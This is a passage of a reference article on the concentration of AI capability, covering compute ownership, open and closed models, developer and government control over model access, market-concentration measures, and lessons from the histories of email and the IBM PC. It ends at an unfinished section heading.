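# Open infrastructure and shared governance as responses to the concentration of AI capability

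## What is concentrated in AI, and what it would take to keep control dispersed

AI capability is concentrated when a few actors can build, run or deny access to the most capable AI systems. Those actors are large technology companies, a handful of AI developers, and the governments that can give them orders. One response is to regulate the owners through competition law, licensing or safety rules. Other responses change the structure of the technology so that fewer people depend on any one owner. These include published protocols that anyone may implement, data that users can move between services, AI models that anyone can download, publicly funded computing, and governance shared among the people a system affects.

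Most of these ideas are older than modern AI. Engineers tried versions of them on email, personal computers and phones, but a company often ended up in charge anyway, usually because it held a control point. A control point is a part of a system that others cannot do without and that one actor can price, change or close. A system can be open almost everywhere and still have one. Capture happens when one actor, or a small group, gains lasting control over something meant to serve many. A system is non-capturable if the way it is built prevents capture, or at least lets everyone else carry on without whoever gained control.

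### The layers of an AI service

An AI assistant depends on several layers with different owners. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack with computing power, data and models at its core. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls the same three the "chokepoints" of the AI economy. Three more layers matter for who controls what: the protocols that connect systems, the applications people use, and the context an assistant has gathered about its user.

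Computing power, or compute, is the easiest layer to measure. The research group Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, which express the capacity of any AI chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a widely used processor. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the latest quarter in the series, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share is chips it designed itself. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia, which gives Nvidia some control over the supply of compute too. Entry is expensive, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and data-centre companies will have capital expenditure of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion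 in 2027.

The best-known AI developers mostly rent the chips they use. The table combines two Epoch AI sources: the median estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and the ownership information in *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
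| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Presumably mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Presumably mostly its parent, Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly the company itself |

The intervals are wide, and the top two could easily be in the reverse order. The right-hand column is more certain. OpenAI and Anthropic control two of the strongest model families and rely on companies that also develop or sell AI for nearly all their computing. However, Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, though it expects their share could grow considerably within a few years.

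Training data has no comparable unit of measurement. According to Brookings, companies control it through proprietary formats, exclusive licences and systems that cannot work with those of other makers. A company with many users has a further advantage because their activity supplies data it can use to improve its next product.

At the model layer, the best closed models are several months ahead of the best open-weight ones. A closed model runs only on machines its developer has approved, and customers reach it over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, but often not the data or code that produced them. Since January 2026 the gap has averaged four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the size of the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight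 models*, while the UK government's AI institute put it at four to seven months that summer, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

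A lag of a few months is small, yet nearly all the money goes to closed models. Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech that found closed models took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by August 2026. Wheeler's explanation is lock-in, where developers build on one company's model and then find it costly to leave. That is probably part of the reason, but the two percentages also imply that closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use as open models. Some of the revenue gap is therefore a gap in price, and the 80% is the better guide to how many people depend on closed models.

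Lock-in works largely through the protocol layer. An application sends requests to a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules about what a program may ask for and in what form. The model's owner writes those rules and can change them. Brookings notes that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the interfaces to its GPT-3.5 model.

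The applications layer is above the protocols, and its control point is access to users. A company that already owns a search engine, an office suite or a phone operating system can put its own assistant in front of people who weren't looking for one. The last layer is context, meaning the conversations, memories, files and instructions that fit an assistant to its user. As context accumulates with use, the user has more to lose or redo when moving to a rival.

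Looking at one layer at a time can be misleading. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues for studying the network of dependencies between layers, because several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. In the table, for example, Google helps supply the computing for Anthropic's Claude, so a customer who switches from Claude to Google's Gemini changes developers but still relies on Google for computing.

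### Who decides who may use the strongest model

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share the same underlying model and price. Any customer may use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that limit its use in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic approves through one of two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The difference hardly matters for most work. On one benchmark of scientific research in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. But the difference may matter a great deal to a team that defends a hospital network against intruders, and that team would need Anthropic's permission, though no more money, to use Mythos instead of Fable.

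Anthropic gives a serious reason for this, which is that the same abilities could help someone mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Even if one accepts that reason, Anthropic chooses the criteria, judges the applicants and can revise its decisions, and the people affected did not appoint it and cannot replace it. This is unaccountable control, meaning power over a system whose holder need not answer to those affected and cannot be removed by them. The term describes the arrangement and is not a judgment of how Anthropic behaves within it.

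Marciniak argues that private control is most dangerous when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. Mythos meets these conditions unevenly. Few people need it to take part in ordinary life, and a refused applicant can turn to other developers or to an open-weight model some months behind. How opaque Anthropic's decisions are, and whether they can be effectively reviewed, depends on how Anthropic chooses to run its programmes.

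States can also take hold of a control point, as the US government had done with Anthropic five months earlier. Anthropic had released Fable 5, an earlier version of the public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. To comply, it switched both models off for all customers. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government acted because researchers at Amazon had used Fable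 5 to obtain information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter allowed organisations on a government list to use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Fable 5 returned with extra restrictions that sent some cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model.

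The US government's intervention suspended general access to Fable 5 for eighteen days, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the first time a government had done this to an AI model. The suspension was too short to amount to lasting control, but it showed that a state can cut off access to a model without chips or models of its own if it has jurisdiction over the company that has them. Customers in cities such as Berlin and Nairobi lost the service by order of a government they had no vote in.

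Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Its statement objected to the procedure and called for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Those four criteria would also be a good standard for a company's own access programme.

### What "open" can mean

People who want AI to be less concentrated often ask for it to be open. "Open" can mean at least four different things, and a system can be open in any one of these senses without being open in the others.

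Open access means that anyone may use or download something, regardless of who controls its development. For example, Meta developed and released PyTorch, a software toolkit for building AI models. Sieker and colleagues place it on the lowest of six levels in their scale of how public an AI system is, because it is highly accessible but the public has limited control over it. Anyone can likewise download an open-weight model, but people outside the company that made it have no say in the next version.

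An open protocol is a published set of rules by which separate systems exchange messages, and it gives anyone the right to build software that follows those rules. Email has worked this way for decades, though two companies now run most of it. The protocol guarantees that a newcomer can join, but not that it will attract users or that other providers will accept its messages.

Data portability is the ability to take one's data out of a service and use it in another. Using the data elsewhere is the difficult part. If no rival service can read the exported file, the user is no better able to switch. Even complete portability covers only the departing user's own data, so it doesn't keep them in touch with the people who stay.

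Shared governance means rules under which several independent parties jointly decide how a system changes. It is the only one of the four that directly addresses who is in charge, and the one most often missing. Much of Wheeler's Brookings history of the internet can be read as an example of its absence. Today's large platforms grew up on open standards and on networks that had to carry everyone's traffic alike. Once dominant, they closed what they had built on top, which he compares to pulling up a ladder after climbing it. The openness he describes covered access and protocols but gave the public no part in later decisions about the closed services, and he looks to government oversight to supply one.

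### Exit, voice and forking

If someone is going to keep control, the next best thing is for users to be able to discipline them. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of doing so in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means that dissatisfied customers take their business elsewhere, and the company learns from the lost revenue that something is wrong. Voice means having a say through a complaint, a vote, a contract negotiation or a lawsuit. Companies have more reason to listen to complaints when customers can credibly threaten to leave. But when leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the remaining customers lose their best advocates.

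Leaving an AI provider is easy for a casual user but hard for an institution. Marciniak lists data, workflows, security processes and staff skills as things a customer may have adapted to one company's products. These adaptations make switching difficult even when a rival model is just as good. Influencing a provider is harder still. A large customer can negotiate, but an individual has to accept the terms of service or go without.

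Open software adds forking, which is less familiar outside computing. People fork a project when they copy its code, specification or model and develop it independently. Forking resembles exit, except that those who leave take a copy of the project with them. An unpopular decision by those who run the original may therefore create a competitor that starts with everything they have made. The threat of a fork can be enough to make them run the project well, even if nobody ever forks it.

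However, a fork needs maintainers and users as well as legal permission. In AI the obstacle is mostly money. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it and train it further, whatever its developer does next. But building a successor that keeps up with the frontier takes training data, code and a great deal of compute, none of which comes with the weights. Users of a closed model can't fork it at all because they don't have its weights.

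### How regulators measure concentration

Competition authorities have a standard number for how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index or HHI, and its second name belongs to the same Hirschman. One squares each firm's share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the leader contributes about two thirds of the total with only half the market. If the two smaller firms merged, the index would rise to 0.50. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many small firms scores close to 0. US officials follow the method in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which uses percentages instead of fractions, so their scale runs to 10,000 and the three-firm market scores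 3,800.

US agencies now consider a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.18 (1,800 on the official scale). Five equal firms score 0.20, which is above the threshold, and six score 0.167, which is below it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 0.25 in 2010, the figure given on an older Department of Justice page, and returned to 0.18 in 2023 because they judged that the original fitted the law and the evidence better. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post.

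If the five developers in the table above are treated as the whole market, their median compute gives an HHI of about 0.22. That is highly concentrated under the current threshold but only moderately concentrated under the 2010 one. Most arguments about an HHI are about which companies to count as part of the market. This figure should be treated with caution because it leaves out the many other companies that use AI chips, and including them would lower it.

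The index measures how evenly firms divide a market, not what their users can do, which is a deeper limitation when the goal is to disperse control. Six equal companies would fall below the threshold even if each had a closed model, secret rules and no way for users to take their data elsewhere. A single cooperative whose members elect and dismiss its managers would score 1, the maximum concentration.

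### Five tests

The five tests below are this reference's own synthesis, meant to capture what market shares leave out. They do not add up to a score, because a system can do well on four and still come under one actor's control through the fifth.

1. Can anyone build a compatible version without permission? A published specification is a good start, but patents, trademarks, a compulsory certificate or one undocumented interface can each give somebody a veto. So can the power to change the specification faster than others can follow.

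2. Can users leave with their data and identity and still reach others? Identity here means the address or account by which other people and programs know a user. Someone who takes every file but loses the address has to rebuild their connections one at a time, and many will stay put to avoid it.

3. Who can change the rules, and who can remove the people who change them? Many projects consult their users. Far fewer let users dismiss those in charge, and without that power consultation lasts only as long as the people in charge find it convenient.

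4. Who pays for the costly part, and can they withdraw it? In AI the costly part is usually compute. OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, by the estimate of Epoch AI, and volunteers cannot replace sums of that kind. Even much smaller projects face the problem. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its OLMo model, data and code included, but relies on commercial computing infrastructure, and Sieker and colleagues rank it below a fully public system for that reason.

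5. Could the rest carry on if the main operator turned hostile? "Hostile" should include bankrupt, under new ownership, or under orders from a government. For customers of Fable 5 the answer in June 2026 was that they could fall back on Anthropic's weaker models or go to a competitor. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines would have noticed nothing that evening, though they would have been using a model some months behind.

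## Email: an open protocol run mostly by two companies

Anyone may set up a mail server, and no company owns the rules by which servers exchange messages. The main set, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), dates from 1982. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body open to anyone, still maintains it and has approved a revised version as a full Internet Standard, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action* notice.

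Google and Microsoft now receive the mail for more than a third of the internet's popular domains, and almost anyone who sends email in volume has to meet their conditions. They gained this influence without taking over the protocol, because SMTP lets each receiver decide whether to deliver a message.

### How a message reaches its recipient

Suppose a customer writes to orders@hillbakery.example. The part after the @ sign is a domain, a name that the bakery has registered and renews each year. The customer's mail program passes the message to an outgoing server, which has to find out where the bakery receives its mail. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The outgoing server looks up hillbakery.example in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, and reads the domain's mail exchanger (MX) record, which contains the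 name of the server that accepts its mail. If a domain has several MX records, the outgoing server first tries the one with the lowest preference number.

The outgoing server then connects to the bakery's server, which sends a greeting. The outgoing server identifies itself, and the bakery's server replies by listing the optional features it supports. The outgoing server then sends the two addresses and the message, and gets back a numeric code. A code in the 200s means the bakery's server has accepted the message, one in the 400s means the sender may try again later, and one in the 500s means the server has refused it.

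The two operators can do all of this without a contract or an introduction. But an accepted message still goes through a spam filter, which sends it to the inbox, sends it to the junk folder or discards it. Filters can also cause the server to refuse a message before it is accepted. SMTP doesn't specify how filters should sort or block messages.

### Who can take an address along

If the bakery uses Google for its mail, its MX record contains the name of a Google server. To move to a small local host, the bakery opens an account there and changes the record. Other mail servers then look up the new record and deliver to the new host. The bakery has to copy its old messages across, but its email address stays the same, so customers notice nothing.

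Someone with a gmail.com address can't move it to another provider. Google owns the domain, so only Google can edit its MX records, and those records apply to every mailbox at the domain. A departing user can ask Google to forward new messages, but those messages still pass through Google. Otherwise the user has to tell every friend, bank and online shop about a new address.

Both people use the same open protocol, but only one owns the domain in their address and can change providers without changing addresses. A domain usually costs only ten or twenty dollars a year, but a person has to buy it before handing out the address.

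### How control moved to the filter

SMTP by itself doesn't check who wrote a message, so a sender can put any address in the From line. This helped spammers and fraudsters, and receivers responded with filters that track the reputation of each sending domain and IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet). A machine that has sent spam gets a bad reputation, and a new machine is also at a disadvantage because it has no reputation yet.

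Three authentication methods now help filters decide whose reputation to consult:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list, published in the DNS, of the machines that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature. The receiver can use it to check which domain signed a message and whether anyone has altered the content since.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects those checks to the From line that the reader sees.

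SPF and DKIM alone don't stop a fraudster from registering a domain, passing both checks for it, and putting a bank's address in the From line. DMARC addresses this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From line. The bank can also publish a policy asking receivers to do nothing special with messages that fail ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

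A receiver can ignore that request. In the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) write that "the final handling of any message is always a matter of local policy". A receiver may accept a message that fails the DMARC check and reject one that passes. Authentication identifies who is responsible for a message, and the filter's owner decides how much weight to give that information.

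The large providers' policies have forced mailing lists to change how they handle mail. About ten years ago, some big consumer mail services began to publish DMARC "reject" policies for their own domains. A mailing list resends a subscriber's message from its own server, often with a footer that breaks the signature, so the copy fails DMARC. Receivers then refused legitimate mail, and list software could unsubscribe the people whose servers had refused it. The standard now advises providers not to publish "reject" if their users might post to lists, and it forbids receivers to refuse a message on that policy alone. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take such precautions and that their own advice is unlikely to change this. List software now works around the problem by rewriting the From line.

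### The rules for senders

Google and Yahoo began enforcing new conditions for senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who emails personal Gmail accounts to have SPF or DKIM, use an encrypted connection and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day needs both SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record, and one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail. A domain that reaches this threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, and since November 2025 Google has refused more mail that doesn't comply. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* are much the same, except that Yahoo won't disclose its threshold for bulk senders.

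Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with similar authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer addresses. It had given about a month's notice in Puneeth's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), but it changed the penalty on 29 April, six days before the rules took effect. Microsoft would refuse messages that failed instead of sending them to the junk folder, according to its statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Microsoft's own pages are still inconsistent about the penalty. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describe the junk folder first and refusal later, while its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* mentions only refusal.

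The rules are mostly sensible because they make fraud harder and unsubscribing easier, and they rely on published methods that anyone can use. But the companies wrote them, chose when they took effect and can revise them alone. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) reports that DMARC moved onto the IETF's standards track only on 20 May 2026. By then Google and Yahoo had required it of bulk senders for more than two years.

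Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, written for a direct-marketing firm, analyses daily DNS data on a million popular domains. DMARC adoption jumped when the 2024 rules arrived, and 458,467 of the domains had a record by July 2026. However, the owners of only 46.9% of those domains ask receivers to quarantine or reject every message that fails. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contains only the policy "none", which is the minimum that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft accept. So the large providers could get senders to meet the requirements for delivery, but most senders did no more than that.

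The filters also affect small operators who never send 5,000 messages in a day. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for family mail, commented under Berezin's article that Gmail usually marks his messages as spam and that Hotmail reports he is on a block list. Berezin replied that this is almost certainly Microsoft's internal list and that removal requests sometimes get no answer or a canned reply. One operator's experience can't show how common the problem is, but it is consistent with the companies' published terms. Microsoft may refuse connections from changing IP addresses, which most home internet connections have, and Google doesn't accept requests from mail providers to be added to a list of trusted senders.

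### How much of email the two companies handle

MX records are public, so anyone can count which companies receive mail for which domains. Three such counts give quite different pictures.

The oldest study has the most careful method, though its data end in 2021. Liu and colleagues followed 93,538 domains that stayed on the Alexa list of the million most popular websites from 2017 to 2021. MX names can mislead. The domain gsipartners.com, for example, had an MX record under its own name that led to a machine run by Google. The researchers therefore also examined each mail server's greeting and security certificate. In a test on 200 random .com domains with unique MX records, the names alone identified the right provider for only 79. Measured with the fuller method, Google's share of the popular domains rose from 26.2% to 28.5% over the four years and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%, while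 the share that ran their own mail servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%.

Berezin covers a longer period with a simpler method. About 659,000 of his million domains have MX records, and he assigns each to a provider by the name in the record. On this measure, self-hosting fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on 18 July 2026, when Google had 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%. No other named provider had more than 1.9%. The source of the domains changed from Alexa's list to the Tranco list in 2022, so a different mix of websites may explain some of the ten-year fall. It can't explain all of it, because self-hosting fell another half a percentage point in the last thirty days of the series.

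*State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026), published by a company that sells DNS data, is the widest count, covering 30.3 million domains regardless of popularity. Google handles 12.0% of them and Microsoft 9.6%, or about 14% including domains that buy its service through the web host GoDaddy. Providers outside the top twenty handle 53%. Rob's explanation is that most domains belong to small businesses whose email came bundled with their website. German hosting companies alone serve over 8% of the total. Some of the domains are parked, though, and may never receive mail that anyone reads.

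| Count | Domains | Date | Google | Microsoft | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 93,538 long-standing popular domains | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin | About 659,000 popular domains | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Rob | 30.3 million domains of all kinds | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | No figure |

The rows don't form a time series, and self-hosting didn't nearly triple between 2021 and 2026. Berezin's figure is probably higher because he counts some domains as self-hosted when their providers' servers have hostnames under the customers' own domains, and because his list includes many newer and less established sites. The trend is more reliable than the levels. Within each of the first two studies, the two leading providers grew while self-hosting shrank.

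None of the three counts mailboxes or messages. Google and Microsoft don't run email for most domains, even among popular sites. They may well run most mailboxes, since large organisations and hundreds of millions of individuals use them, but DNS records can't show whether they do.

The counts help show which countries have jurisdiction over email. Liu and colleagues found that 65% of the popular domains ending in .br, Brazil's country code, used Google or Microsoft for email in June 2021. US law can compel both companies to hand over messages wherever they store them and whatever the customer's nationality. Mail providers in Russia and China had few customers outside their own countries.

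### A low index and an unavoidable filter

By Berezin's figures, Google adds 0.218² ≈ 0.048 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and Microsoft adds 0.168² ≈ 0.028, or about 0.08 together. Even if every other hosted domain belonged to a company with a 1.9% share, those companies would add only 0.007, and the self-hosted domains are each so small that they add almost nothing. The index is therefore less than half the 0.18 threshold for high concentration. By Rob's figures, the two leaders add only 0.02.

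Suppose a charity writes to 20 organisations picked at random from Berezin's domains. The chance that none of them uses Google is 0.782²⁰, or 0.7%, and the chance that none uses Microsoft is 0.832²⁰, or 2.5%. The charity therefore has a 97% chance of needing to satisfy both companies. Using Rob's much lower shares, the chance is 80% with 20 recipients and 99% with 50. Anyone who writes to more than a few dozen strangers can hardly avoid a provider with a tenth of the market.

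Even this understates the concentration, because gmail.com counts as only one of the 659,000 domains, however many people use it. The 21.8% consists almost entirely of organisations that use Google's mail service under their own domain names. Google's sender rules apply to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, which are barely counted in that share, and not to mail sent to these organisations.

Every email provider controls delivery to its own users, much as only one phone company can connect a call to a given subscriber, however many companies compete for customers. Telephone regulators call this a termination monopoly. But in email, if a small host blocks Google's mail, its own customers lose touch with a large part of the world, whereas few Gmail users will notice if Google blocks the small host. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023) makes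 this point about large mail servers and adds that the small operator has little recourse.

Senders can't influence a mail provider by threatening to leave, because they aren't its customers. If Gmail's filter is too strict, its users could punish Google by leaving, but they seldom know which messages they never received. Senders do know, or can find out, but they have neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's terms, because they have nothing to withdraw and no vote on the rules.

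### Two readings of email's history

Email is good evidence that an open protocol can last and can let people who own their domain names switch providers. After more than forty years, a new provider can still join without Google's permission. The internet company Cloudflare started a mail-forwarding service in 2022, and by May 2026 Rob had found it on 173,337 domains. If Gmail shut down, its users would suffer badly, but every other server could still exchange mail.

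The large mail providers could have stopped their customers from writing to people on other services. XMPP, another open protocol, was meant to let users of different chat services write to each other. Nottingham recounts that many of the largest services that adopted it never allowed this, and that some deliberately confined users to their own service. The large mail providers have not done so, presumably because their customers would lose too many correspondents.

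The same history is evidence that open protocols do not keep operators dispersed. Anyone could still run a mail server, but the share of popular domains that did so roughly halved in Berezin's series. Part of the decline was ordinary preference, since specialists can run mail more cheaply than a small firm can, and often more securely. A firm that hires one is not locked in if it can move its domain to another provider at short notice. But spam also made it more expensive for organisations to run their own servers. Nottingham lists the growing complexity of anti-spam measures as one reason they hand their mail to a third party. Each organisation that does so gives the companies running the large filters a little more power over those that still run their own servers.

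The two readings are compatible because they concern different relationships. Concentration is tolerable between a domain owner and its email host because the owner can switch hosts. But a sender cannot avoid the host a recipient has chosen, so that host's control over the sender is unaccountable.

### What standards bodies can do about it

Nottingham argues that open, decentralised standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient. He defines centralisation as one party, or a small group, being able to exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the internet. The causes are often economic, and a standards body has no power over them. It can't force anyone to adopt a standard, and refusing to publish one won't stop a company from dominating the field. This is his own view, not an IETF consensus.

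Email already does some of what he recommends well. He says standards should make it easy to switch providers, which requires several working alternatives and a specification complete enough that one can replace another. The MX record makes switching easy for anyone with a domain. He also wants standards bodies to standardize the features that companies use to lock people in, such as formats for contact lists, and to write specifications that lawmakers can cite when they make interoperability compulsory. He warns against standards that are of little use without extensions, because a powerful company can then make its own extensions a requirement in practice.

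Spam filtering is harder to standardise, because publishing the full rules for what gets through would show spammers how to evade the filter, and even an honest explanation of a refusal can help them. Governance is more promising. Nottingham describes how the DNS, which needs one authoritative list of names, has an oversight body, ICANN, in which governments, operators and users all have representatives. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates also have a joint forum. Email has industry groups that publish good practice, but a small operator blocked by Microsoft must appeal to Microsoft. An independent appeals body could have a particular refusal reconsidered without anyone revealing how the filter works. Such a body would cost money to run, and Nottingham cautions that the interests it governs could capture it.

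### Where the comparison with AI fails

Email differs from frontier AI most obviously in cost. Kamath's family runs its email on two small servers, and nobody can train a frontier model on a budget like that. Newcomers to email mainly needed permission, which an open protocol gives to everyone, but permission to build a frontier model would be of little use to someone who can't pay for the chips.

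Email providers are also closer substitutes for one another than AI models are. Once delivered, a message from a small host is as good as one from Google. A customer who leaves the leading AI model for an open-weight one gets a weaker model, even when switching is easy.

Mail providers also depend on each other, which has probably done more than any document to keep the large ones open to mail from strangers. A company that runs a chatbot can serve its customers without exchanging messages with a rival, and publishing a protocol would not change that. This could change if AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, come to deal regularly with strangers' agents. They would attract spammers and impostors, and somebody would have to decide which unknown agents to let in.

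## The IBM PC and the internet protocols: how open standards moved control

IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981 and published much of the design. By the end of the decade dozens of companies were selling machines that ran the same programs, and IBM no longer controlled the PC's design. Customers could choose among makers, but almost every machine needed an operating system from Microsoft and a processor built to Intel's design. In the same period, a free set of protocols from a US military research programme beat an international networking standard that governments across Europe and North America had endorsed.

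People who want AI to be more open often cite the histories of the IBM PC and the internet protocols. In both cases, openness broke a dominant company's hold, but new companies then gained control of other parts of the system.

### What IBM published and what it bought

IBM bought hardware and software for the PC from other companies, according to the Computer History Museum's *The IBM PC*. Most earlier IBM computers had not relied on outside suppliers. For the PC's processor, IBM chose Intel's 8088 over the more powerful 8086 to save money and time and to use components already on the market, according to TechSpot.

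According to The Digital Antiquarian's *The IBM PC, Part 2*, IBM planned to offer CP/M, an operating system already popular with businesses. IBM failed to agree terms with CP/M's owner, so Microsoft supplied an operating system it had bought from a small Seattle company. Microsoft kept the right to license the system to other manufacturers and did so under the name MS-DOS.

The published design let anyone make expansion cards and programs for the PC. To build a compatible PC, a company also needed the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), a small program on a chip that started the computer and did routine jobs for other software. To show the letter A on the screen, for example, a program put the number of that job and the code for A into the processor's registers and triggered interrupt 16, and the BIOS then displayed the letter. A rival machine had to respond to every such call in the same way,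 or some programs would fail. IBM printed the BIOS code in its technical manual but held the copyright.

### The clean room

Copyright protects the text of a program but lets others write their own program for the same job. It can be hard to prove that they did, because two well-written low-level programs with the same function will look partly alike even if nobody copied anything, as motd.co's *Phoenix Technologies* (2013) points out. Some computer makers did copy IBM's code, and Advent of Computing (2019) names two, Eagle and Cordata, that were sued over it.

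Phoenix Technologies, a Boston software company, kept two groups apart so that it could prove it hadn't copied IBM's BIOS, even if its own code resembled IBM's in places. One group studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what each call did, what a program had to supply and what it got back, without including any of IBM's code. A programmer outside that group then wrote a new BIOS from the specification, according to Poliverso's *Clone Wars*. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* adds that the engineers who wrote the code had never read IBM's manuals.

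This is called a clean-room method. It protects against copyright claims but not patent claims, because a patent covers an invention even if someone else arrives at it independently.

Compaq had already reproduced the BIOS for its own use, reportedly at a cost of $1 million. Its Compaq Portable of 1982 cost $3,590 and ran MS-DOS under licence from Microsoft, and the company sold more than $150 million worth in the first year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Compaq Portable*. Phoenix began licensing its BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984. A newcomer could then buy the processor from Intel, the operating system from Microsoft and the BIOS from Phoenix. Because its competitors could buy the same components, they competed largely on price.

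### IBM's attempt to take the PC back

In 1986 Compaq released the Deskpro 386, which used Intel's newest processor, before IBM had a comparable machine. According to The Digital Antiquarian, business buyers were beginning to say "the MS-DOS standard" or "the Intel standard" instead of "IBM clone".

IBM responded in April 1987 with a new range, the PS/2. Most models had a new bus, the set of connectors and signalling rules through which expansion cards communicate with the rest of the computer. The new bus, Micro Channel, was faster than the old one but didn't accept existing cards. IBM held patents on it and wanted royalties from anyone who used it, and competitors could not have avoided the patents by developing a copy in a clean room. If the industry had adopted Micro Channel, IBM would have regained a control point.

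*The Man Who Beat IBM* (Edwards, 2025) recounts how Compaq's chief executive, Rod Canion, decided to develop an open alternative and share it with competitors. Nine manufacturers announced it in September 1988 as EISA (Extended Industry Standard Architecture). EISA accepted the old cards, so customers could keep using them. It was expensive and sold mainly in servers, but even without wide adoption it assured buyers that the existing standard had a future without IBM. Most makers of ordinary PCs stayed with the old bus.

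Neither new bus lasted. Intel introduced their replacement, PCI, in 1992, but put an industry group in charge of the specification. By 2004 Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems for several years. That share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 0.81, more than four times the threshold for high concentration. IBM agreed to sell its PC business in December 2004.

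### Why the more representative network standard lost

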